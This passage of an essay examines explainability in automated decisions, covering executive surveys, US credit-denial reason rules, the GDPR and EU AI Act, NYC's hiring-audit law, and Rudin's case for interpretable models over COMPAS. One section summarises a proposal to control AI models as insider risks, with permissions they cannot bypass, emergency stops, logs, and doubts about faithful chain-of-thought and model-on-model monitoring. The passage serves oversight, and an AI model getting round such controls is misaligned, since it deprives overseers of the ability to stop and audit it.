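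The wording also differs between accounts of the poll. Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* quotes the full report, in which the comparison is with a decision that is "wrong but traceable". A log of which model version ran, on which data and with whose approval makes a decision traceable, even if nobody can explain how the model turned the data into an answer. Some of the 80% may have wanted only such a log rather than an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

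Most business leaders do not insist on explanations, even if they want them. One explanation is that the question about agents asked who *always* required them to show their work. A sensible company might let an agent sort invoices without giving reasons and still demand reasons for refusing credit. Some executives are willing to go much further. Dataiku's *94% of UAE Data Leaders Admit They Can't Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025) reports that 72% of the 100 people Harris interviewed in the United Arab Emirates would trust an agent to make business decisions on its own even without explainability. In the same group, 62% were not very confident that their AI systems could pass a basic audit.

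People also trust systems they can't explain. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), based on research by the market analysts IDC, reports that trust in generative AI is 200% higher than trust in traditional machine learning, although the older methods are much easier to explain. SAS suggests that people trust AI more when it seems human, whether or not it is reliable.

Executives are also under pressure to deploy AI. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), which draws on a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives, reports that 72% of the American respondents said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. An executive who refuses every opaque system risks falling behind competitors that use them.

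The best evidence that the worry is real is the 52% who said they had delayed or blocked agents, because they were reporting something they had done. In Dataiku's *71% of CIOs Say They Have Until Mid-2026 to Prove AI Value* (2026), 85% of chief information officers said that gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects. The two figures do not show a rise, since the later poll asked different people a broader question. Neither figure separates abandoned projects from those that were briefly delayed.

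The surveys suggest that executives want explanations for some uses of AI and accept AI without them for many others. They do not show that explanations bring a financial benefit. McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report a material financial benefit from AI, but a company with that much to spend is probably large and already a heavy user of AI. Accuracy mattered to the data leaders in the 2025 poll, 74% of whom would return to processes managed by people if the AI's error rate exceeded 6%. The published results do not include the error rate of those human-managed processes.

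### The reasons an American lender must give

Businesses must legally explain some decisions, and a refused loan is the clearest case. When a bank's scoring system turns down a loan applicant in the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the bank to notify her of this "adverse action" within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The bank must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

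*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a federal regulation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a bank that denies credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The bank may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

The agency's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points score to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The numbers below are invented, and the pass mark is 200.

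| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who only just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Age of automobile | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 145 | 200 | 220 |

Her largest shortfall is on debt whichever average the bank uses. If the bank gives two reasons, however, the second is length of residence when it compares her with applicants who only just passed, and payment history when it compares her with all applicants. She is 20 points short in each case. Both lists are accurate, but they might lead her to do different things before she applies again. Even when anyone can add up the score, the bank can correctly explain its refusal in more than one way.

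A bank's duty to explain why it denied a loan is quite narrow. The bank does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor that mattered even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the car. The agency thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

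A black box makes even this narrow duty difficult, because it has no column of points to compare. In a neural network, the effect of a short residence may depend on her income, her debts and every other input at once. The bank must therefore use a post hoc method to estimate how much each factor contributed. McKinsey names two that are widely used, SHAP and LIME, and suggests that loan officers can use such tools to explain approval patterns "confidently" to customers and regulators. But under the CFPB's interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to requiring faithfulness. A bank that sends a plausible but wrong explanation has broken the rule, although the applicant will probably never find out.

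A bank that buys a credit score from another company must still explain why it refused an applicant. Under the interpretation, passing on the factors that lowered the score is a separate disclosure that does not satisfy this duty. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the duty either. If the score puts the applicant in a borderline group and a loan officer then refuses her, the bank must give reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. The bank could avoid most of the difficulty by using a simple score. A contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO and a comparison of models by researchers at the business school INSEAD have tested how much accuracy a simple score loses.

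The CFPB explicitly applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the agency's sample form when the real reason is something else. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it did not object to either circular specifically, but said that many of the withdrawn documents went beyond the law and that it now prefers to issue guidance only where doing so reduces the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

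The regulation still applies in December 2026, so the woman in Ohio is entitled to her reasons, but lenders are under less pressure to provide them. In the same notice, the agency announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, although other federal regulators and state attorneys general share some of its powers. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of them to refusal notices. But one limits what she could do with her reasons, because the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that fell more heavily on one group. If "length of residence" excluded far more black applicants than white ones, she could no longer use the regulation to challenge it on that ground alone.

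### The European right to an explanation

If the same woman lived in Vienna, she could ask for a fuller explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, in a case about a much smaller sum than a car loan.

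A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain the logic of the assessment or to say adequately why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

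According to the Swiss legal site CDBF, the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data behind each factor, the formula for the score and the values that went into it. The Court of Justice set a different standard, which its press office summarises in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The judges suggested that it might be more useful to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

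For the car loan, the bank might say that it would have approved her if her debts had been €3,000 lower. This is more helpful than the American notice, which would give only "debt relative to income". A bank can produce this explanation even from a black box, by rerunning the model with lower debts until the answer changes. The demand to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" is harder to meet by rerunning the model, because the new result shows that lower debts would have changed the outcome but not how the model weighed them. A small rise in income might also have changed the outcome.

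Austrian law had generally protected trade secrets, such as the formula for a credit score, against such requests. The CJEU ruled out any general exemption. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling gives European borrowers roughly what the American Medical Association wants for patients, with the same limit when the model is a neural network.

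Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the borrower could put her question to the bank that refused her. She would not need to show that the decision was fully automated, which matters because bank employees often make the final decision on the basis of a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

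As of December 2026, it is unclear whether a borrower can already invoke this right. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it. For now, the GDPR gives the borrower a firmer legal basis because it applies in full.

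### What bank supervisors ask of models

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, who care less about a single refused borrower than about the losses a bad model could cause. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main American bank regulators, set out an influential approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They defined model risk as the harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They wanted models to be challenged by people who did not build them and who had the expertise and authority to demand changes.

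Regulators asked bank reviewers to check whether a model's predictions matched what later happened, whether it still worked as markets and customers changed, and whether it was conceptually sound, meaning that its design and assumptions made sense for its purpose. A bank can do the first two checks without understanding the model. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge, because a reviewer who can't tell how a neural network uses a variable cannot easily say whether that use is reasonable. The regulators also asked for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works and what its limits are.

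The guidance allowed banks to use models they could not fully inspect, including those they already bought from suppliers who kept the details secret. A bank using such a model was expected to ask the supplier for test results and to rely more on its own tests of how the output changed with the inputs. Extra testing could therefore partly replace understanding, at least for a supervisor concerned with the bank's losses. Regulation B makes no such allowance for the reasons a bank gives when it refuses credit.

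### Control as a substitute for understanding

Some business leaders think companies should stop waiting for explanations and focus on limiting what a model can do. Nadella published the best-known version of this advice on 10 October 2026. He fully accepts the executives' complaint that nobody can trace a frontier model's behaviour to its training data or parameters, the way engineers could trace traditional software's behaviour to a particular piece of code. He adds that companies are nonetheless giving such models sensitive data and letting them take important actions.

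Nadella's solution is to treat models as insider risks, as companies already treat powerful employees. He does not think models are necessarily malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies have spent decades learning to limit the damage employees can do by verifying their identities, restricting their access and recording their actions. Nadella wants the same controls for models, with the restrictions in separate software that the model cannot bypass or alter. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task at any time, which he compares to an emergency brake.

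He still calls it non-negotiable that companies can read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. But he would not depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make this text consistently faithful to how the model reached its answer. He is equally wary of using one model to check another, which can produce "nested black boxes". In his view, the best system "enables us to trust the model the least". He wants every important action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, so that a company can reconstruct how an outcome came about without relying on the model's own account.

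Microsoft sells software that manages identities and permissions, so Nadella, like Dataiku and SAS, is recommending something his company supplies. His argument is still good for agents that act. If an agent that manages invoices tries to pay an unknown account, a spending limit stops the payment whether or not anyone understands why the agent tried. A complete log would also make most actions traceable, which would address the fear of untraceable decisions that executives described to Harris.

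It works less well when the harm lies in a judgement the model was allowed to make. A credit model that wrongly refuses an applicant has not exceeded its authority, and each refusal looks like ordinary business, so people may see no reason to pull an emergency brake. Nadella's call for continuous testing of the whole system would help reveal a pattern of bad refusals, but only after some people had gone without loans.

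The comparison with employees fails at the same point. A loan officer's account of her decision may be a rationalisation, as a radiologist's may, but the bank can question her about a particular case and usually check her answers against the file, and she knows she may lose her job over it. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated his advice at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November 2026, arguing that every model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. A bank that followed this advice could tell a refused borrower which model had assessed her, when, and with which data. In the United States it would still have to give her the principal reasons for the refusal, which the audit trail might not contain.

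## The argument that everyone affected must be able to understand and contest

Doctors and executives want explanations because they have to answer for decisions. In *The imperative of interpretable machines* (2020), the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the social psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Tessa West argue that the people who have to live with those decisions, such as rejected job applicants, need explanations too. They use "interpretability" to mean that people can understand a computation and its outcome and, if necessary, contest them. This requires more than a model that a person can follow, because an applicant might be able to add up her own score and still have nobody to complain to.

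Stoyanovich and colleagues are mostly concerned with software that scores and ranks people, for instance for jobs, loans and university places. New York City had promised to open up the software its government used, and in 2018 it convened the first task force in the United States on automated decision systems. A year later the task force recommended using such systems where they bring benefits, reduce harm and promote fairness and transparency. Stoyanovich and colleagues doubt that these principles can become policy while the public does not trust the government to manage AI, and they see explanation as the way to win that trust. They ask what to explain, to whom and why, and how to tell whether an explanation works.

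### What to explain

American and European laws already distinguish between explaining an outcome and explaining the process behind it. When an employer's software ranks applicants, the outcome may be one woman's place in the ranking, or the share of all women who get an interview. The process is the set of rules used to score applicants. Stoyanovich and colleagues add a third thing to explain, which is why the rules are justified, an idea they take from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. An employer may know how many points an applicant loses for a gap in her career and still have no good reason for deducting them.

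In machine learning the rules come from the training data, so justifying them includes explaining why the developer chose that data. The same algorithm can make different kinds of mistake after training on different datasets. Software that predicts crime from past police records, for example, often reproduces a historical bias towards poor or black neighbourhoods, and nobody could discover this from the algorithm alone. Anyone who can run the finished model can test it on new cases, so Stoyanovich and colleagues go too far when they say that it is impossible to know how an algorithm will behave without access to the training data. Such tests would not, however, justify the choice of data.

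Stoyanovich and colleagues base their main reason for explaining the process on research into procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how decisions are made. Studies of hiring, legal disputes and policing have found that people will accept outcomes that may not benefit them if they think the process was fair. Stoyanovich and colleagues expect the same to hold when an algorithm assists the decision. They therefore want developers to consider the interests of different groups before anyone has seen the outcomes, because afterwards each group knows which rules favour it.

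### Who needs the explanation

Researchers have mostly studied what programmers need from an explanation. Stoyanovich and colleagues want them to study the needs of the people a decision affects, professionals such as doctors and judges who take responsibility for it, and the auditors and regulators who check that systems comply with the law. Each group needs a different kind of explanation.

People's existing loyalties also affect how they receive explanations. People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, and they distrust decisions in which their group had no part. Stoyanovich and colleagues give the example of liberal and conservative American politicians who accuse technology companies of political bias. In such disputes, who the programmers are can matter more to people than whether a news source is accurate, so publishing the ranking formula might do little to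 change their minds.

People also judge right and wrong partly by intuition, and they judge a decision differently when a computer makes it. In research on driverless cars, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred not to ride in one. A car designed to minimise deaths could therefore lead to more deaths if it puts buyers off a safer technology. This example counts against the argument that explanation builds trust, because these people understood the rule and it still put them off.

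### A label for a ranking

Stoyanovich and colleagues propose a label like the ones on packaged food. It would be short and standardised, and would give people only what they need for a particular decision. Others had suggested that developers write such labels by hand, but Stoyanovich and colleagues want software to generate them, at least partly, as it processes the data. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) describe a program that does this in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*. They argue that the vendor should bear the burden of explaining a ranking, just as food companies have to label their products because shoppers cannot set up a chemistry lab to test them.

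Suppose an employer ranks 200 applicants, half of them women, and interviews the top ten. With invented figures, the label might contain the following.

| Part of the label | What it describes | This ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The factors the designer chose, with their weights | Coding test 50%, experience 30%, degree grade 20% |
| Ingredients | The factors most closely associated with a high rank | Coding test, then experience |
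| Stability | Whether a small change in the data or weights would alter the ranking | Unstable: 0.1 points separate 10th place from 11th |
| Fairness | Whether a group does worse than chance would explain | Fair: 3 of the top 10 are women |
| Diversity | The make-up of the top ten and of all applicants | Under-30s are 80% of the top ten and 40% of applicants |

The degree grade is in the recipe because the formula uses it, but it is not among the ingredients because the applicants' grades are so similar that they hardly affect who gets an interview. Yang and colleagues found the same thing in a real ranking of computer science departments. The formula included students' average admissions test scores, but these were very similar in the top ten departments and across the whole ranking.

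The stability line is useful to the applicant in 11th place, who missed an interview by a meaningless margin and has good grounds to ask for a second look. The fairness line is less helpful than it looks, because with only ten places, "fair" means little more than that luck could explain the result. If the employer had picked ten names at random, three or fewer would have been women about 17% of the time, so the ranking would pass a statistical test for fairness at the usual 5% threshold.

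A lender could use the same label, with payment history and debts in the recipe. Yang and colleagues used a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers in one of their demonstrations. The label would describe how the lender ranks everyone, but not which factors counted against a particular borrower. A refused borrower would therefore also need a notice that states those factors, as American refusal notices must.

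The recipe is short because the ranking is a weighted sum. A neural network has no such recipe, and a list of its main ingredients would be a post hoc explanation that might not be faithful. The label also doesn't justify the ranking. An applicant can learn from it that the coding test counts for half, but not whether people who do well on the test are good at the job.

### What people do with a label

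Stoyanovich and colleagues themselves warn that disclosure does not always have the intended effect, since calorie labels do not always change how many calories people consume. They quote the economist George Loewenstein, who explains that someone short of money may use the labels to get more calories per dollar. A $3 Big Mac with 540 calories provides 180 per dollar, while a chicken sandwich with 360 calories at a similar price provides about 120. Health officials hoped for a different choice, but the label still worked if its purpose is to let people make their own informed decisions.

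They conclude that researchers need experiments to find out which kinds of disclosure work and for what purpose. They leave open whether people understand a label and whether it creates trust. Stoyanovich co-authored an experiment on explanations in 2022. They also ask whether having to produce a label would lead programmers to change the algorithm, which could help even applicants who never read the label.

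### Trust, distrust and fair procedures

Better understanding should sometimes make people trust a system less. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), submitted to New York City's consumer and worker protection department, describes tests of two products that infer job applicants' personalities from their documents. One, Crystal, frequently produced different profiles from the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. The other, Humantic AI, produced different profiles of the same person from a résumé and a LinkedIn page. An applicant who knew this would be right to distrust both products, and an explanation that led her to do so would be a good one. But the researchers found these faults by varying the inputs, which they could do without understanding how either product worked, so the case supports testing at least as much as explanation.

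Procedural justice has a similar weakness, because people can accept a wrong decision. An employer could put every applicant through Crystal in the same way, tell them about it in advance and explain the result politely. Some would then accept a rejection that depended on the format of a file.

People can also reject a procedure they understand. Stoyanovich and colleagues blame a lack of procedural justice for the anger when New York's most selective high school filled only seven of its 895 places with black students. But the school admits pupils by their marks in a single entrance exam. That rule was public, and many critics objected to its results.

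The right to contest is an important part of their definition because it allows somebody to correct a wrong outcome, which understanding alone does not do. But it works only if the applicant suspects a mistake and a person with the authority to change the decision has to listen.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The city's task force dealt with the government's own software, which the city still has trouble tracking. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a state audit found New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list included a record number of tools.

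The city went further with employers. Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion, if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and sex bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the software and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

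The main measure in the audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

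For software that gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, which means parity. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer who interviewed only those 20 would see no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision.

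Stoyanovich took part in the deliberations on the law. In her testimony, she suggested that notices to candidates mattered more than the bias audits that officials had concentrated on. She asked for labels that would show applicants the factors in a decision, both before the screening and after the result. She also asked for audits that checked whether the software worked at all. An invalid personality test can pass a bias audit, since even a tool that chose at random would select people from every group at about the same rate. She later warned that weak audits could lead to "fairwashing", according to NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*, but also called the law much better than having none.

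Measured against the 2020 paper, the law mainly requires explanations of outcomes for groups. It requires a little information about the process and no justification of the rules, and it gives applicants almost no way to contest a result. They may ask for a different kind of assessment, but an employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

### What the audits of the law found

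A few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for the audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. If two companies use the same software, the law may cover only the one that gives the score more weight. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

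None of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Wright and colleagues also cite research in which statements about equal opportunity and diversity reduced applications from minority job seekers, so even a notice that people find and read may backfire.

Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime.

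Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits, and a single audit can contain dozens.

Even the published ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. By this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same make-up as the rest,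 the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits used artificial data instead of real applicants, which the rules allow when there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, so their results provide no information about the software.

New York has not tried labels, so these failures do not refute the proposal for them. But they suggest that labels would fail in the same way if employers could decide whether they needed one and choose the data behind it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit all audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place.

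The agency has not been checking closely. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the right department. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, another firm that conducts bias audits, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

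The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains. This is a serious gap because applicants usually learn about the software from the employer's notice, so if the employer breaks the law by giving no notice, they are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

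Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

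## The argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

A ranking needs a label only when people cannot easily read its formula. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather have a formula people can read than a black box with an explanation attached. She considers the latter a poor substitute, partly because she thinks such explanations often misrepresent how the model works.

Rudin defines an interpretable model fairly broadly, as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what experts know about the subject. For structured data, this usually means using few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In a credit model, it might mean that an extra missed payment can never lower the predicted risk.

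### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It rates a person's risk from 1 to 10, and the questionnaire behind it has 137 items. Some concern the person's criminal record, but one is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

She compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give the whole of it:

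1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In tests that repeatedly held back a tenth of the data, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0%. Rudin reports that the two also make similar proportions of each kind of mistake. Both are wrong about a third of the time, so the example doesn't justify much trust in either.

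It is also a better argument against secrecy than against complexity, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and its formula is probably fairly simple. The evidence about complexity is in the same paper, where Angelino and colleagues found their lists as accurate as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reports that a weighted sum of two features also matches COMPAS's accuracy.

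The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, objected to the two-feature result in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said the researchers had probably built and tested their formula on the same sample and had not validated it externally. The CORELS test did use people left out of training, but they came from the same county, so it was not an external validation either. The company also said that a tie confirms that COMPAS predicts well. That may be true, but equal accuracy gives a court no reason to prefer the secret score to the free one.

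Anyone can see what is wrong with the short list. It predicts that a 20-year-old man arrested for the first time will be arrested again, but stops predicting this when he turns 21. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, their reply to critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) do not recommend using the list, and say its advantage is that people can criticise it. Angelino and colleagues also warn against making policy with such lists, which do not account for how much worse it may be to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one.

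### How an algorithm finds a short list

The list looks like something a judge might have made up, but CORELS chose it by giving every possible list a score and looking for the lowest. The score adds the share of people the list gets wrong to a penalty for its length:

score = share of errors + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy the designer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to be included. A three-rule list that is wrong 33% of the time would then be preferred to a ten-rule list that is wrong 30% of the time, because the seven extra rules remove only three percentage points of error.

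| | Errors | Length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | 0.33 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Ten rules | 0.30 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.40 |

The shorter list wins, although it makes more mistakes. If λ were below about 0.0043, the longer one would win. A person therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Angelino and colleagues used a λ of 0.005 for their comparison with COMPAS. At that value, the three-rule list in this invented example would win narrowly (0.345 to 0.350).

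Finding the best list is hard because there are far too many to try one by one. Older methods add the most helpful rule, then the next most helpful, and never revise earlier choices. According to Rudin, they can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead eliminates whole groups of lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and a particular set of four rules already misclassifies 33% of people. Every list that begins with those rules must score at least 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, since later rules cannot undo the errors and only add to the length, so CORELS can discard all of these lists without evaluating them individually.

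Once the algorithm has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that the remaining one has the lowest score. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute on the Florida data. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from a fixed set of rules, so a different kind of model might still do better.

Rudin describes similar work on points scores, including an algorithm that chooses whole-number points to give accurate predictions with few items. One of her medical collaborators had spent months attempting this by hand. A short list of pixels would mean nothing, so for images her group built neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin says these networks are about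 as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

### Mistakes in the form

Even a good formula can produce a wrong score if someone makes a mistake filling in the form. Rudin counts more than 130 entries for COMPAS. If each of 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

equivant disputes the number of entries. It says that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the questionnaire assesses what help a person needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent offences uses at most 26 of the items. The choice of number makes a great difference.

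| Entries that affect the score | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin) | 73% |
| 26 (at most, for the violence score) | 23% |
| 6 (equivant) | 6% |
| 3 (the CORELS list) | 3% |

If equivant is right, the argument from typing errors is much weaker against COMPAS, though not against models that use 130 inputs. Each mistake also matters more in a short model. Entering four prior offences instead of three for a 30-year-old reverses the CORELS prediction, whereas one error among 130 entries may barely change the score. Simple systems have failed this way too. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a California case in which someone understated a defendant's criminal history on a very simple form. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

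The stronger argument for interpretable models is that people who notice a mistake can check whether it changed the result. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, and spotted the error on his form only afterwards. He could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. With the CORELS list, he could have worked out the results with and without the error in a few seconds.

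Secrecy also makes it hard to check what a company says about its model. COMPAS's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which risk falls by the same amount with each year of age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the Florida scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with hardly any record. These points would form a straight line if the equation were right, but the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. The company replied that the equation was an informal description. By then the news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias in an influential analysis that assumed a straight-line relationship with age. Rudin and colleagues think the accusation was probably mistaken, but they could not prove it because they lacked many of the model's inputs.

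### Facts that the score leaves out

A judge usually knows things about a defendant that are not in the database, such as that the crime was much worse than the charge suggests or that the defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme. To combine such facts with a score, the judge needs to know whether the score already includes them and how much the other factors count. The COMPAS score does not include the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest possible risk score. Judges are supposed to account for the seriousness of the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

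Suppose a published score gave two points for being under 25 and one for each earlier conviction. A judge could decide that joining a treatment programme should offset one conviction and take off a point. If the score is secret, the judge can't tell how many points to take off. Rudin and colleagues argue that the judge must then either ignore the score and rely entirely on unexplained personal judgement, or more or less follow it, in which case a score meant to be advisory determines the decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS and emphasised that judges may discount its score.

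A judge can see at once that the CORELS list leaves out the current charge, but the list gives only a yes-or-no prediction, so it does not help the judge decide how far to adjust the risk for that charge. A points score would be better for this purpose, even if it were no more accurate.

### Who profits from secrecy

Rudin argues that black boxes persist largely because they make money. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but nobody will pay for three rules they can memorise. If the formula is wrong, a prisoner may spend extra years in jail while the company loses nothing. She compares this with the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, which also profited from their judgements while other people bore the losses.

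Her second example is BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars and other models showed dangerous pollution. The US government had a free, well-tested index that would have given a reliable answer. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong with BreezoMeter's model.

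The argument is weaker where customers can recognize a bad product and switch to another, as people checking the air quality could. But a defendant cannot choose a different risk score, and it is the defendant, rather than the court that buys the score, who serves the sentence.

### Why a simple, accurate model is likely to exist

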